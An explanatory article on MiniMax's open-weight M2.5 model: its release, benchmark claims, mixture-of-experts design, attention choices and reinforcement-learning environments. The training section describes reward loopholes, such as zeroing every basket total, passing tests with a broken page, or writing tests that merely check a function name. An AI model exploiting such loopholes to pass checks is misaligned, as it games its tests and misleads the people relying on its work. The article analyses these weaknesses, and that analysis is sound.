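# MiniMax M2.5: the low-cost open-weight AI model of February 2026

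## MiniMax and the February 2026 release

MiniMax M2.5 is a large language model for programming and office work. The Shanghai company MiniMax announced it on 12 February 2026 and released it as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run them on their own machines. At the launch, MiniMax reported that M2.5 had solved 80.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real faults in published software. The company compared it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models on sale, and said its output cost a tenth to a twentieth of what those three firms charged. MiniMax has since followed it with M2.7, M3 and, in December 2026, M4.

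### The company

MiniMax's founding is usually dated to December 2021, as in Liu's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* (2025), though an article on SpaceDaily gives 2022. The disagreement is mostly about which step counts as the founding, since the company registered its parent in the Cayman Islands in June 2021 and started research in January 2022. The founders came from SenseTime, a Chinese firm known for computer vision, and one of them, Yan Junjie, is chief executive.

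MiniMax made its name with consumer apps, including Talkie, which lets people chat with AI characters, and Hailuo AI, which generates video. Its draft prospectus counted more than 212 million individual users, including everyone who had ever used one of its products. An average of 27.6 million were active each month in the first nine months of 2025, and about 1.8 million people paid. Customers outside mainland China brought in 73.1% of revenue. According to the prospectus, running models for customers accounted for more than 90% of MiniMax's cost of sales in each full year on record, and cost of sales was 76.7% of revenue in those nine months of 2025. These costs help explain why the company cares so much about cheap models, since a model that needs less computing for each answer improves MiniMax's own accounts as well as its customers' bills.

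MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. It sold its shares at HK$165, the top of its indicated range, and raised about HK$5.54 billion, according to TechNode's *MiniMax lists in Hong Kong as largest IPO* (2026). The share price rose on the first day and again after the M2.5 launch, despite a lawsuit. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have been suing MiniMax for copyright infringement since September 2025, according to The Decoder's *MiniMax M2.5 promises "intelligence too cheap to meter"*. Later in February 2026, Anthropic accused MiniMax and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so that they could improve their own models.

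### From M2 to M2.5

During 2025 MiniMax was building agents, models that carry out a task over many steps using tools, for internal jobs such as coding, sorting user feedback and screening résumés. It found the leading closed models too slow and expensive and the open-weight ones not capable enough, and *Open-Weights Coding Leader* reports that it built M2 for this work. MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025. The model scored 69.4% on SWE-bench Verified, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2% and GPT-5 at 74.9%.

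According to MiniMax's dated list of posts, M2.1 followed on 23 December 2025, with better results in languages such as Rust, Java, Go and C++. In early 2026, The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year* relayed a report that MiniMax was preparing an "M2.2" for the holiday. MiniMax instead released M2.5, 51 days after M2.1.

mlabonne (2026), a blogger who reviewed the release as it came out, notes that M2.5 kept the architecture of M2. The network was no larger either, so the improvement has to come mainly from further training. Olive Song, a MiniMax engineer, put the whole training period at about two months, which would mean that work on M2.5 began slightly before M2.1 was out. MiniMax promoted this pace, saying that its series had improved on SWE-bench Verified faster than the Claude, GPT and Gemini families had. That may well be true, but M2 started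 several points lower, and the early points on a benchmark tend to be easier to gain.

### The week of the release

Sources differ on whether MiniMax released the weights on 12 February, the date of the announcement, or slightly later. NVIDIA (2026) gives 12 February, and SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7* found that the model's repository on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, dates from that day. But MiniMax (2026) dated the model's licence 13 February, and mlabonne, writing just after the announcement, could not yet find the files. The simplest explanation is that MiniMax opened the repository on the 12th and added the files a little later, perhaps on the 13th. Time zones may account for part of the difference.

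On 14 February MiniMax published a post on Forge, the system it had used to train the model. A full technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), did not appear until May and covers M2 to M2.7. Early evaluators of M2.5 therefore had the company's scores, paid access to the model and, soon, the weights, but only an outline of how MiniMax had made it.

The timing was no accident. Reuters' *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock* (2026) describes a scramble among Chinese developers to publish before the Lunar New Year holiday, a year after the company DeepSeek had startled the industry with its R1 and V3 models. In the three weeks from 27 January, Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, lists ten main open-weight releases. Two of them matter most for comparison with M2.5:

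- **Kimi K2.5**, from Moonshot AI, came out on 27 January. It builds on a model with a trillion parameters and, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, learned from images and text together.
- **GLM-5**, from Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), came out on 11 February, the day before M2.5. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) gives it 744 billion parameters, of which it uses 40 billion for any one token, and a score of 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

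M2.5 is much smaller than either, with about 230 billion parameters, of which it uses about 10 billion at a time. Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 on 15 February.

### One bug fix, from complaint to score

Most of the claims about M2.5 concern software work, such as handling bug reports. For example, a customer tells an online shop that its site crashes whenever someone opens an empty basket, and the shop, which keeps its code in a shared repository, gives the complaint to the model.

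The model is a set of files that hold its parameters, or **weights**. These are numbers, set during training, that determine which text the model is likely to produce after any other text. They stay the same while the model works on the basket.

Before the model processes the complaint, software splits it into **tokens**, units of text that are often part of a word. M2.5 has a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens. The model computes the probability of each possible next token from the tokens so far. The software then picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process. Developers who use the model through MiniMax pay per token, at a higher price for tokens the model generates than for those it receives.

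Everything the model considers at once must fit in its **context window**. SemiAnalysis lists M2.5's as 196,608 tokens, which matches the 192K in MiniMax's technical report (192 × 1,024). A large shop's code may well exceed that, in which case the model has to find the few files that matter.

It can do so only as an **agent**, because a language model on its own only writes text. In an agent, surrounding software carries out the requests that the model writes. If the model writes a request to search the code for "basket", the software runs the search and adds the results to the context, which the model reads before writing its next request. It might open a file, reproduce the crash, change two lines, find from the tests that it has broken the discount calculation, and try again.

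The software around the model, called the **scaffold**, supplies the tools, the standing instructions and the loop, and it affects how well the model performs. Using the same weights each time, MiniMax reported scores on SWE-bench Verified of 80.2% with Anthropic's Claude Code (whose standing instructions MiniMax had replaced), 79.7% with Droid and 76.1% with OpenCode. A shop that uses a different scaffold from the one behind a published score should therefore expect a somewhat different result.

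A **trajectory** is the full record of one attempt, including every file the model opened, every command it issued and every result it read. M2.5's trajectories on SWE-bench Verified used an average of 3.52 million tokens per task, about eighteen times the capacity of its context window. MiniMax gave no breakdown of the figure, but it is probably so high because the scaffold sends the accumulated history back to the model at every step, and the same tokens are counted each time. An agent that takes 70 steps with an average of 50,000 tokens in context uses 3.5 million, even if it writes only a small fraction of them.

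**Reinforcement learning** uses such attempts to improve the model's weights. MiniMax collected real bug fixes from GitHub, the largest host of shared code, and drew two groups of tests from each. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the faulty program and should pass once the bug is fixed. For example, a test might check that an empty basket opens and shows a total of zero. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass before the repair and should still pass afterwards, such as a test that a basket with three items shows the right total. They are meant to catch repairs that do new damage. Without them, a model could "fix" the shop by making every basket's total zero. The model attempts the repair in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project, and its reward depends on the test results. Training then adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. Nobody needs to write out the correct steps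 for the model to copy.

A **benchmark** uses much the same setup but does not change the model's weights. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problem reports from GitHub that human reviewers have checked, and a model's score is the share of problems for which its fix passes the project's tests. MiniMax ran the set four times and averaged the results. It had also trained M2.5 on a great many exercises of this form, so a high score is good evidence that the model can fix well-specified bugs. The score is weaker evidence about qualities that no test measures, such as whether the shop's programmers would want to maintain the code.

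### What MiniMax claimed

MiniMax promoted M2.5 as matching the best models at coding, doing useful office work, and costing so little that customers could stop thinking about the price.

MiniMax called the model state of the art in coding. Besides the 80.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, it reported 51.3% on Multi-SWE-Bench, which tests similar repairs in several programming languages. It also reported narrow leads over Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified when both models ran in the same scaffold: 79.7% to 78.9% in Droid and 76.1% to 75.9% in OpenCode. The OpenCode lead amounts to one problem in five hundred. These results suggest that M2.5 was about as good as Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, but they hardly show that it was better.

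The parity did not extend to everything. MiniMax's own table on Hugging Face gives M2.5 a score of 86.3 on the mathematics test AIME25, compared with 95.6 for Opus 4.6, 96.0 for Gemini 3 Pro and 98.0 for GPT-5.2. The day after the launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis called the model an "incremental upgrade" in *MiniMax M2.5* (2026). M2.5 scored 42 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many kinds of tests, compared with 40 for M2.1, 47 for Kimi K2.5 and 50 for GLM-5. The index is too broad to refute a claim about coding, but it does count against MiniMax's unqualified description of M2.5 as a "frontier model".

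MiniMax claimed that M2.5 could produce finished Word documents, PowerPoint decks and Excel financial models. It said that senior professionals in finance, law and the social sciences had helped to set the standards and build the training data. Its main evidence was an average win rate of 59.0% against "other mainstream models" on GDPval-MM, its own benchmark, in which a language model picks the better of two attempts at a task. That average could include a loss to the strongest model, offset by wins over weaker ones. MiniMax also said that M2.5 was already completing 30% of the company's tasks and writing 80% of its newly committed code. Outsiders cannot check either number, and the first depends heavily on what MiniMax counts as a task.

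MiniMax promoted the model's low cost with the slogan "intelligence too cheap to meter" and described that cost in three ways. The first was the price per token, where the tenth-to-a-twentieth comparison uses only output prices. The second was the price per hour, which was $1 to run the model continuously at 100 tokens per second, or $0.30 at 50. The third was the price per completed task, which matters most to a customer who needs a bug fixed, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses too many. MiniMax said that a SWE-bench Verified task cost a tenth of what it cost with Opus 4.6. mlabonne thought the price was the most interesting thing about the release, but did not find the model consistent enough for production work.

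## How a 230-billion-parameter model runs on 10 billion at a time

M2.5 uses only about 10 billion of its 230 billion parameters at a time, so each token takes little computation, at least while the context is short. MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, describes this idea as "mini activations can unleash maximum real-world intelligence". Ten billion active parameters may not be enough for the hardest work, and MiniMax's later models use more.

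### One token's path

Suppose the model is processing the online shop's code and reaches the token "basket". The software looks up the token in a table and retrieves the list of 3,072 numbers that represents it inside the network. The list then passes through 62 layers, each of which adjusts it in two steps.

The first step is **attention**, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer computes a *query* from the list for "basket" and compares it with a *key* stored for each earlier token. It converts the results into weights that sum to one, then uses them to average another set of stored numbers, the *values*. If an earlier line of code emptied the basket, a high weight on that line brings in that information. Each layer runs 48 such queries in parallel. In what is called grouped-query attention, six queries share each set of keys and values, so the layer stores 8 sets instead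 of 48.

The second step is the mixture of experts. Each layer of M2.5 has 256 small blocks of weights, called experts, and puts the list through 8 of them, whereas a conventional "dense" network would use one large block. A router gives every expert a score and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps each score to a number between 0 and 1. Many earlier designs used softmax, which forces the scores to add up to 1, so one expert's score can rise only if others fall. With sigmoid, several experts can score close to 1 at once, and MiniMax reports that this made routing develop more smoothly during training.

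Routers can easily end up relying on a few experts, which then get most of the training while the rest stay nearly useless. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but this can make the model worse at predicting text. MiniMax gave each expert a learned bias that raises or lowers its score, which let it make the penalty much smaller.

The layer combines the outputs of the 8 chosen experts and passes the adjusted list to the next layer, which has its own router and its own 256 experts. Across all the layers, one token goes through 496 of the network's 15,872 experts. The name "expert" is a little misleading, since nobody assigns them subjects and training determines what each one does. After the last layer, the network compares the list with a second table to get a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

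MiniMax trained the original weights on 29.2 trillion tokens of text. It used 19.9 trillion in the main phase and budgeted 9.3 trillion for a later phase, in which it lengthened the context window from 8K to 32K and then to 192K.

### What the small active share saves

The configuration that SemiAnalysis reproduces is detailed enough to check MiniMax's totals. An expert consists of three grids of 3,072 by 1,536 weights, or about 14.2 million parameters. Adding up the parts gives:

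| Part of the network | Parameters stored | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 224.7 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Attention | 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion |
| Routers | 0.05 billion | 0.05 billion |
| Token tables | 1.2 billion | left out |
| Total | 228.7 billion | 9.8 billion |

The stored total matches the parameter count of the files on Hugging Face and is slightly below the technical report's 229.9 billion. The active total matches the report's 9.8 billion only if it excludes the token tables. The model uses the output table to generate every token, so 10.4 billion would be a fairer figure for text generation.

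Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so M2.5 needs about 2 × 9.8 billion = 19.6 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same size would need 2 × 229.9 billion, or about 460 billion, which is more than 23 times as many. The same ratio applies to training, which is usually estimated at six operations per active parameter per token. By that estimate, the original training run took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and the dense model would have taken about 4 × 10²⁵.

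These sums leave out comparing a token with everything before it, which takes more computing as the context grows. For each earlier token, a query head needs 128 multiplications and 128 additions to compare the query with the key, and the same again to add in the value. That makes 512 operations, or about 1.5 million per earlier token across 48 heads and 62 layers. At around 13,000 tokens of context, this work equals the 19.6 billion operations that the weights require. At the full context of 196,608 tokens, it reaches 300 billion. A dense model with the same attention layers would then need only about 2.4 times as much computing as M2.5. The small active share therefore helps least on long agent tasks, which MiniMax built the model for.

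M2.5 needs as much memory as a dense model with 230 billion parameters, because the router may choose any expert for the next token and the machine has to have all of them ready. The weights take about 230 GB at 8 bits per parameter, the precision in which MiniMax released them, and about 115 GB when compressed to 4 bits. A machine could keep the experts on a solid-state drive and load only the chosen ones, but that could mean moving up to 7 GB for every token, which takes about a second on a fast drive.

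A server that handles many users at once uses nearly all the experts. If tokens were assigned to experts at random, a batch of 32 tokens would use about 64% of the experts in each layer, and a batch of 128 would use about 98%. Real routing is not random, but large batches should still use most of the experts. The processor therefore does far less arithmetic than it would for a dense model, but it still has to fetch most of the weights.

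The stored keys and values take memory on top of this. The configuration file for M2 on Hugging Face gives a head dimension of 128, so each token adds 2 × 8 × 128 numbers in each of 62 layers, or 126,976 in all. A full context comes to about 25 billion numbers, or 50 GB at 16 bits and 25 GB at 8 bits. If heads didn't share keys and values, they would take six times as much memory. Four users with full contexts would need 200 GB at 16 bits, nearly as much as the weights. A published recipe for serving MiniMax M2.5 splits the model across four processors and stores the keys and values at 8 bits.

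### Many small experts or a few large ones

MiniMax compared small and large experts in two much smaller models. Both had 17.8 billion parameters, used 2 billion of them per token and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One model used 2 of its 32 large experts at a time, while the other used 8 of 128 experts that were each a quarter of the size. The model with small experts scored 24.1 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 32.5 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. The model with large experts scored 19.6 and 29.7.

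A likely reason is that small experts allow many more combinations. There are 496 ways to choose 2 experts from 32, but about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 from 128. The network can therefore tailor its processing more closely to each token without doing more computation.

The other gains were small: 0.4 points on the knowledge test MMLU, 0.4 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and 0.7 on the reasoning test KorBench. The ARC-Challenge result is very weak evidence, because both models scored under 28% on questions where guessing would score about 25%. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, reads the experiment as evidence that smaller experts can help at a fixed computing budget, by an amount that depends on the task. That limited conclusion seems right to me.

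However, the experiment held active parameters fixed at 2 billion, so it supports using small experts but cannot show how small the active share can safely be.

### Why every layer uses full attention

Attention accounts for most of the computation in long tasks, so MiniMax had a strong reason to look for a more efficient method, and it had already tried one. Its earlier models MiniMax-01 and M1, which had about 456 billion parameters with 45.9 billion active, according to systems-analysis.ru, combined full attention with a more efficient method called Lightning Attention. The hybrid appeared to match full attention on standard tests, but at larger scale MiniMax found clear weaknesses in reasoning that links several facts. M2.5's configuration specifies full attention in all 62 layers. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* mistakenly lists Lightning Attention as part of the model, an error perhaps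 carried over from the older models.

For M2, MiniMax tested **sliding-window attention**, in which a layer looks only at a fixed number of recent tokens. It mixed such layers with full-attention ones in various proportions and continued training the variants on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The technical report compares one hybrid with the full-attention baseline, first after general training and then after fine-tuning on example answers:

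| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| *After general training* | | |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER, common words, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, multiple queries, 128K tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| MTOB, translation into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| *After fine-tuning* | | |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 75.3 | 72.7 |
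| IFBench (following instructions) | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 32.5 | 21.0 |

In the common-words test, a model must find the words that occur most often in a long list, so a model that misses part of the list will miscount. The hybrid did as well as full attention at 32K tokens but fell 18 points behind at 128K. It also did much worse on MTOB, which tests translation of a rare language using reference material placed in the context.

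Results on the short tasks are mixed. The hybrid scored higher on IFBench and on the retail tasks in τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, but much lower on the telecom tasks. Such large differences in both directions suggest that some of them are noise. The long-context results support MiniMax's choice much more strongly, and coding agents spend much of their time working with long contexts.

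MiniMax also had practical reasons to avoid more efficient kinds of attention. The software for them was less mature and often could not reuse the stored results for a shared opening stretch of text. Agents depend on that reuse because they resend the same history at every step. Raschka points out that these are limits of particular implementations and need not apply to every efficient method. The sliding window's failure in the experiment is also weak evidence about methods that select tokens by content, because a sliding window discards tokens by age, regardless of content.

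### Drafting several tokens at once

A language model normally runs its network once for every token it writes. Much of each run is spent fetching weights from memory while the processor's arithmetic units sit idle. **Multi-token prediction** makes better use of each run. M2.5's configuration specifies three small additional modules that predict the tokens after the next one, and the main network then checks all the predictions together.

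Suppose the modules draft "items", "." and "length" as the next three tokens in the shop's code. The main network processes all three in one pass and computes its own probabilities at each position. If the first two tokens pass the check against those probabilities and the third fails, the software keeps "items" and "." and replaces "length" with the main network's choice, so the single pass yields three tokens.

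When the software always takes the most probable token, the output stays the same because the software keeps a drafted token only if the main network would have chosen it. When it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the standard method uses a subtler rule. The software accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability the main network gives the token and *q* is the probability the draft module gives it. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which *p* is greater than *q*, in proportion to *p* − *q*.

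For example, suppose there are two possible tokens, A and B. The main network gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the draft module gives them 80% and 20%. The software drafts A 80% of the time and accepts it in three cases out of four, so A appears 60% of the time. It drafts A and replaces it with B 20% of the time, and it drafts B another 20% of the time, so B appears 40% of the time. These are exactly the main network's probabilities, so a poor draft module slows generation but doesn't change the quality of the text.

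The gain is probably smaller for a mixture of experts than for a dense model. Checking four tokens together may use as many as 32 different experts in a layer, instead of the 8 used for one token, so the processor must fetch more weights.

Multi-token prediction can also improve the main network, because predicting further ahead gives it more to learn from. In the 17.8-billion-parameter test model, adding one module raised the MATH score from 19.6 to 21.3 and KorBench from 14.1 to 15.0. MMLU fell by 0.1, so MiniMax's statement that the method "consistently improves" performance is a bit too strong. MiniMax trained M2 first with one module and later with three, copying weights from the main network into the new modules. It trained the modules alone until they stabilized, then trained them together with the main network, which worked better than keeping the main network frozen throughout.

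People who download M2.5 get the speedup only if their serving software supports drafting and the files include the drafting modules. Alauda's *MiniMax-M2.5 (W8A8)* warns that one compressed copy lacks the modules, although its configuration lists them. MiniMax's own files also seem to lack them, since the experts, attention layers, routers and token tables account for essentially all of the files' 228.7 billion parameters.

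### What MiniMax did next

M2.5 had evidently not reached the limit of what 10 billion active parameters can do in software work, because MiniMax kept improving its models for a while without making them larger. M2.7, released on 18 March 2026, has the same layers and experts as M2.5 and a slightly longer context window of 204,800 tokens. By MiniMax's figures, the score rose from 26.6 to 39.8 on NL2Repo, a test of building a whole code repository from a written description, and from 51.7 to 57.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 85.2 to 81.8.

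Then the models grew:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Attention | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | 4.3% | full | 192K |
| M2.7 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | 4.3% | full | 200K |
| M3 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 5.4% | mostly sparse | 1 million |
| M4 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 2.4% | sparse | 1 million |

MiniMax launched M3 on 1 June 2026, within weeks of the report that defended full attention. It also accepts images and video. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*, the model has 60 layers, and the first three are dense. Each of the others has 128 experts and uses 4 per token, plus a shared expert that processes every token. Each expert is four times as large as one of M2.5's.

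*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method M3 uses in 57 of its 60 layers. The method divides the context into blocks of 128 tokens. A lightweight index scores the earlier tokens and rates each block by its best-scoring token. The layer then applies ordinary attention to 16 selected blocks, or 2,048 tokens, however long the context is. One of the 16 is always the block that contains the current token. Unlike a sliding window, this method can include a much earlier passage if it is relevant.

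The index still has to look at the whole context, but it does so cheaply. For a context of *N* tokens, the operations in one layer are:

- Full attention: 2 × *H* × *d* × *N*²
- Sparse attention: *K* × *d* × *N*² + 4 × *H* × *d* × *N* × 2,048

Here *H* is the number of query heads (64), *K* the number of key-value heads (4) and *d* the head dimension (128, which is also the size of the index). At a million tokens, sparse attention needs 28.4 times less computing. Lai and colleagues measured smaller gains in speed on NVIDIA's H800 processors, where the model took in text 14.2 times as fast and generated it 7.6 times as fast.

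They also tested quality on a model with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. Trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, the sparse version scored 67.2 on MMLU against 67.0 for full attention, and 77.5 against 75.0 on RULER at 32K tokens. In a separate test, they converted a full-attention model to sparse attention and trained it further on long texts. It scored 72.1 on RULER at 128K tokens, against 72.0 for full attention, but lost 2.1 points on a group of HELMET document-ranking and retrieval tasks. This is far better than the sliding-window result. But the published quality tests stop at 128K tokens, an eighth of M3's window, and the paper lists a remaining gap in long-context retrieval as future work.

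MiniMax said that at a million tokens, M3 needs a twentieth of the previous generation's computing per token. The published configurations suggest a smaller saving for the whole network. For the millionth token, an M2-style network would need about 1.6 trillion operations and M3 about 210 billion, seven to eight times fewer. The twentyfold figure fits the sparse layers' attention alone. Nearly half of M3's 210 billion operations come from the three layers that kept full attention. iFeng's *MiniMax开源M3.1 Flash* (2026) reports that MiniMax replaced those layers too in M3.1 Flash, a model of the same size whose weights it released in October 2026.

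M3 has more than twice as many active parameters as M2.5, but its score on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified rose only from 80.2% to 80.5%. It improved more on the harder SWE-bench Pro, from 55.4 to 59.0, and on the web-research test BrowseComp, from 76.3 to 83.5. On NL2Repo it scored 42.1, 2.3 points above M2.7, whereas M2.7 had gained 13.2 points over M2.5 with no increase in size. MiniMax changed the training along with the architecture, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of size. They do suggest that better training helped more than additional active parameters on well-specified coding tasks.

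When MiniMax announced M4 on 3 December 2026, it argued for larger models, writing that they can solve "more complex, frontier-level problems". M4 uses 6.7 times as many active parameters as M2.5. Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) reports that M4 came first among Chinese open models on 27 of the 30 scores MiniMax published, but still trailed the best closed models from abroad. This suggests that about 10 billion active parameters are not enough for everything. M4 still supports the idea that a model needs only a small fraction of its parameters at a time, because the fraction it uses is little more than half of M2.5's.

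That approach needs a lot of memory, and much of M4's design is meant to manage this. A new form of sparse attention in all 68 attention layers cuts the stored keys and values per token to a quarter of the previous version's. The serving system moves most of the remaining keys and values to solid-state drives and keeps only the frequently used blocks in the processor's own memory. The weights are harder to shrink. Even at 4 bits per parameter, they would take about 1.4 terabytes, twelve times as much as M2.5's. MiniMax plans to publish them after safety evaluations, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

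## The tasks and environments M2.5 was trained on

M2.5 has the same network as M2, and MiniMax credits much of the new model's progress to reinforcement learning in "hundreds of thousands of complex real-world environments". An environment is a runnable workspace with a task and a way to score the outcome. The quality of the scoring matters as much as the number of tasks, because the model learns to do whatever scores well.

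### What the numbers count

In February 2026, MiniMax announced that it had trained M2.5 in "hundreds of thousands" of environments, including more than 200,000 for coding in at least 13 programming languages. *Forge* (2026), MiniMax's post about the training system from the same month, gives a figure of only "over a hundred thousand", which counts scaffolds and environments together.

An earlier figure for M2.1 helps in interpreting the coding figure. MiniMax (2026) wrote in January that it had made more than 10,000 GitHub pull requests runnable and had produced more than 140,000 tasks from them, or about 14 from each. M2.5 came out seven weeks after M2.1. If MiniMax counts every task as an environment, growth from 140,000 to 200,000 in that time is plausible. If it counts only separately built workspaces, the number would have had to grow from about 10,000 to 200,000, which is much less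 plausible. At 14 tasks each, 200,000 tasks would come from roughly 14,000 pull requests. The February figure may also include apps built from scratch, which the January figure leaves out.

The Forge post's lower figure of over a hundred thousand is consistent with the 200,000 given elsewhere. MiniMax may have counted only the environments that the training run used, or the writer may have been cautious. The figure can't include every pairing of a task with a scaffold, because MiniMax had connected hundreds of types of scaffold to the system and the pairings would run into the tens of millions.

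MiniMax wrote in its announcement that it had turned most of the company's own tasks and workspaces into environments, and that hundreds of thousands of "such environments" already existed. Taken literally, this means that all of them came from the company's own work, but the coding pipeline draws on public GitHub projects. The sentence probably combines the two sources. Internal work does seem to have had some influence. Dolphin Research's *MiniMax (Trans)* (2026), a summary of the company's results call, reports that managers said watching agents fail at everyday jobs inside MiniMax helped them set goals for the next model.

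The code, forum questions and web pages are real, but models wrote or altered many of the tasks, so "real-world" describes the source material better than the finished tasks. Fourteen tasks built on one pull request can teach different skills, but they offer less variety than tasks from 14 separate projects because they share a code base, its libraries and its conventions.

### From a merged fix to a set of tasks

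Suppose the online shop's code is public and one of its programmers has already fixed the crash on empty baskets. On GitHub, the programmer submits the fix as a **pull request**, a proposed change that other programmers can review before they merge it into the project. A good pull request contains the main parts of a training task: a description of the problem, the changed code and tests that show whether the change works.

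MiniMax collects pull requests and any linked bug reports from public projects with permissive licences. It keeps the pull requests that maintainers merged and that have relevant tests. If the shop's programmer had fixed the crash without a test, MiniMax would discard the pull request.

Next, an agent gets the code running by building a Docker container, which packages the shop's code with the right versions of everything it depends on. The agent writes a build script, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. This works less reliably outside Python, because languages such as Java, Go, Rust and C++ need particular compilers and build tools. In January, MiniMax acknowledged that the process was not yet fully automatic. Some languages and library versions needed expert knowledge, which MiniMax added to the agent's procedure. The pipeline therefore probably favours projects that are tidier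 and easier to build than much commercial software.

MiniMax then sorts the pull requests by type, because each type needs different tests. For the basket fix, it extracts fail-to-pass tests for the crash and pass-to-pass tests for what already worked. It accepts the task as valid if the programmer's own fix (the "golden patch") passes them all. If a pull request adds gift cards to the shop, the tests may call functions that don't exist in the old code, so MiniMax takes the newly added tests and checks that the golden patch passes them. For a change that makes the shop faster, it looks for tests that pass before and after the change but show a stable, significant difference in performance.

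The task can still be unfair. For example, the bug report might mention only that the site crashes, while the test checks that the page shows the words "Your basket is empty", which no model could guess. MiniMax uses a model to compare the description with the tests and add any missing details to the description.

Finally, MiniMax makes variants of the task:

- It plants more bugs in the shop's code.
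- It merges neighbouring changes, so that the model might have to repair the basket and the discount calculation together.
- It turns the task around and asks for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code.
- It asks the model to review a code change and identify defects without running anything, and has a second language model check the review.

Tests are a fairly strong verifier because they run the code rather than relying on someone's opinion of it. But checking that the golden patch passes shows only that a correct fix can pass, and a wrong one may pass too. If the tests check only that an empty basket opens and shows a total of zero, the model could earn the reward with a page that is missing its menu. Tests can also reject a valid fix if they require one programmer's particular choices. Adding missing details to the description reduces that problem, but it may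 also reveal part of the solution and make the task easier than working from a real customer's complaint.

Test-writing tasks also have a loophole. If the programmer's fix introduced a function called `emptyBasketTotal`, a test that only looks for that name in the code would fail before the fix and pass afterwards, without running any of the basket code. Code reviews have the weakest verifier of the group, since the second language model may overlook the same defects as the first. MiniMax calls these tasks only "approximately verifiable".

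### Apps that another agent clicks through

A request to build a new app comes with no existing tests. For these tasks, MiniMax's specialists in web, server, Android and iOS development write templates that specify suitable frameworks, technical constraints and realistic uses. Software fills the templates with randomly chosen details, and a language model expands each filled template into several concrete requests. MiniMax removes near-duplicates and has a model score the rest, rejecting requests that are vague or make little technical sense.

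The specialists also write instructions to correct recurring faults in the model's output, such as template-like gradient backgrounds. The model receives the full instructions while it produces example apps. MiniMax then trains the model on those apps with parts of the instructions removed, so that it learns to follow them even when they are missing.

To check the result, MiniMax uses what it calls an **Agent-as-a-Verifier**. This is a second agent that starts the app in a sandbox and examines it in three layers:

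| Layer | What the agent checks |
|---|---|
| Execution | The app installs, builds and starts, and its page loads without errors |
| Interaction | Buttons and forms respond, and the main features work from beginning to end |
| Appearance | The layout, colours and visual hierarchy look professional |

The agent operates the app through Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser from a program. It marks each criterion pass or fail and has to supply evidence. MiniMax immediately rejects any attempt whose app doesn't run, and decides whether to keep the others as training data based on the share of criteria they pass.

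This is much better than judging an app from its code or a screenshot, because many faults appear only when somebody presses a button. But it can still miss faults that don't show in the interface. For example, a verifier that fills in a checkout form, clicks "Buy" and sees "Order placed" may pass a shop that never saves the order. To catch this, it would need another criterion, such as finding the order again after a restart. Using the app also doesn't reveal insecure password storage or tangled code. The appearance layer is likely to push the model towards a conventional look, even if the customer might have preferred something else.

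MiniMax's own app benchmark, VIBE, uses the same kind of verifier with the same three layers, so a good VIBE score may partly reflect what the model has learned about satisfying such a verifier.

### Terminal tasks from Stack Overflow

MiniMax builds command-line tasks from the complete archive of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Its pipeline, Terminal-Gym, drops posts that are very long, have low scores or lack an accepted answer. It keeps moderately difficult questions on topics such as system configuration, debugging and scripting if a program can check the answer. It then rewrites them to add details that forum posts usually leave out, such as the required tools, the output format and the conditions for success. MiniMax grades the rewritten tasks in four tiers and keeps the top two.

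An agent then writes a Docker environment and a test script for each task. If the test fails when the pipeline runs it, the agent gets a diagnosis and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Next, MiniMax removes hints such as file paths from the instructions, and uses the same tests to score every version of a task. Finally, it filters out easy tasks and favours versions with fewer hints and lower pass rates.

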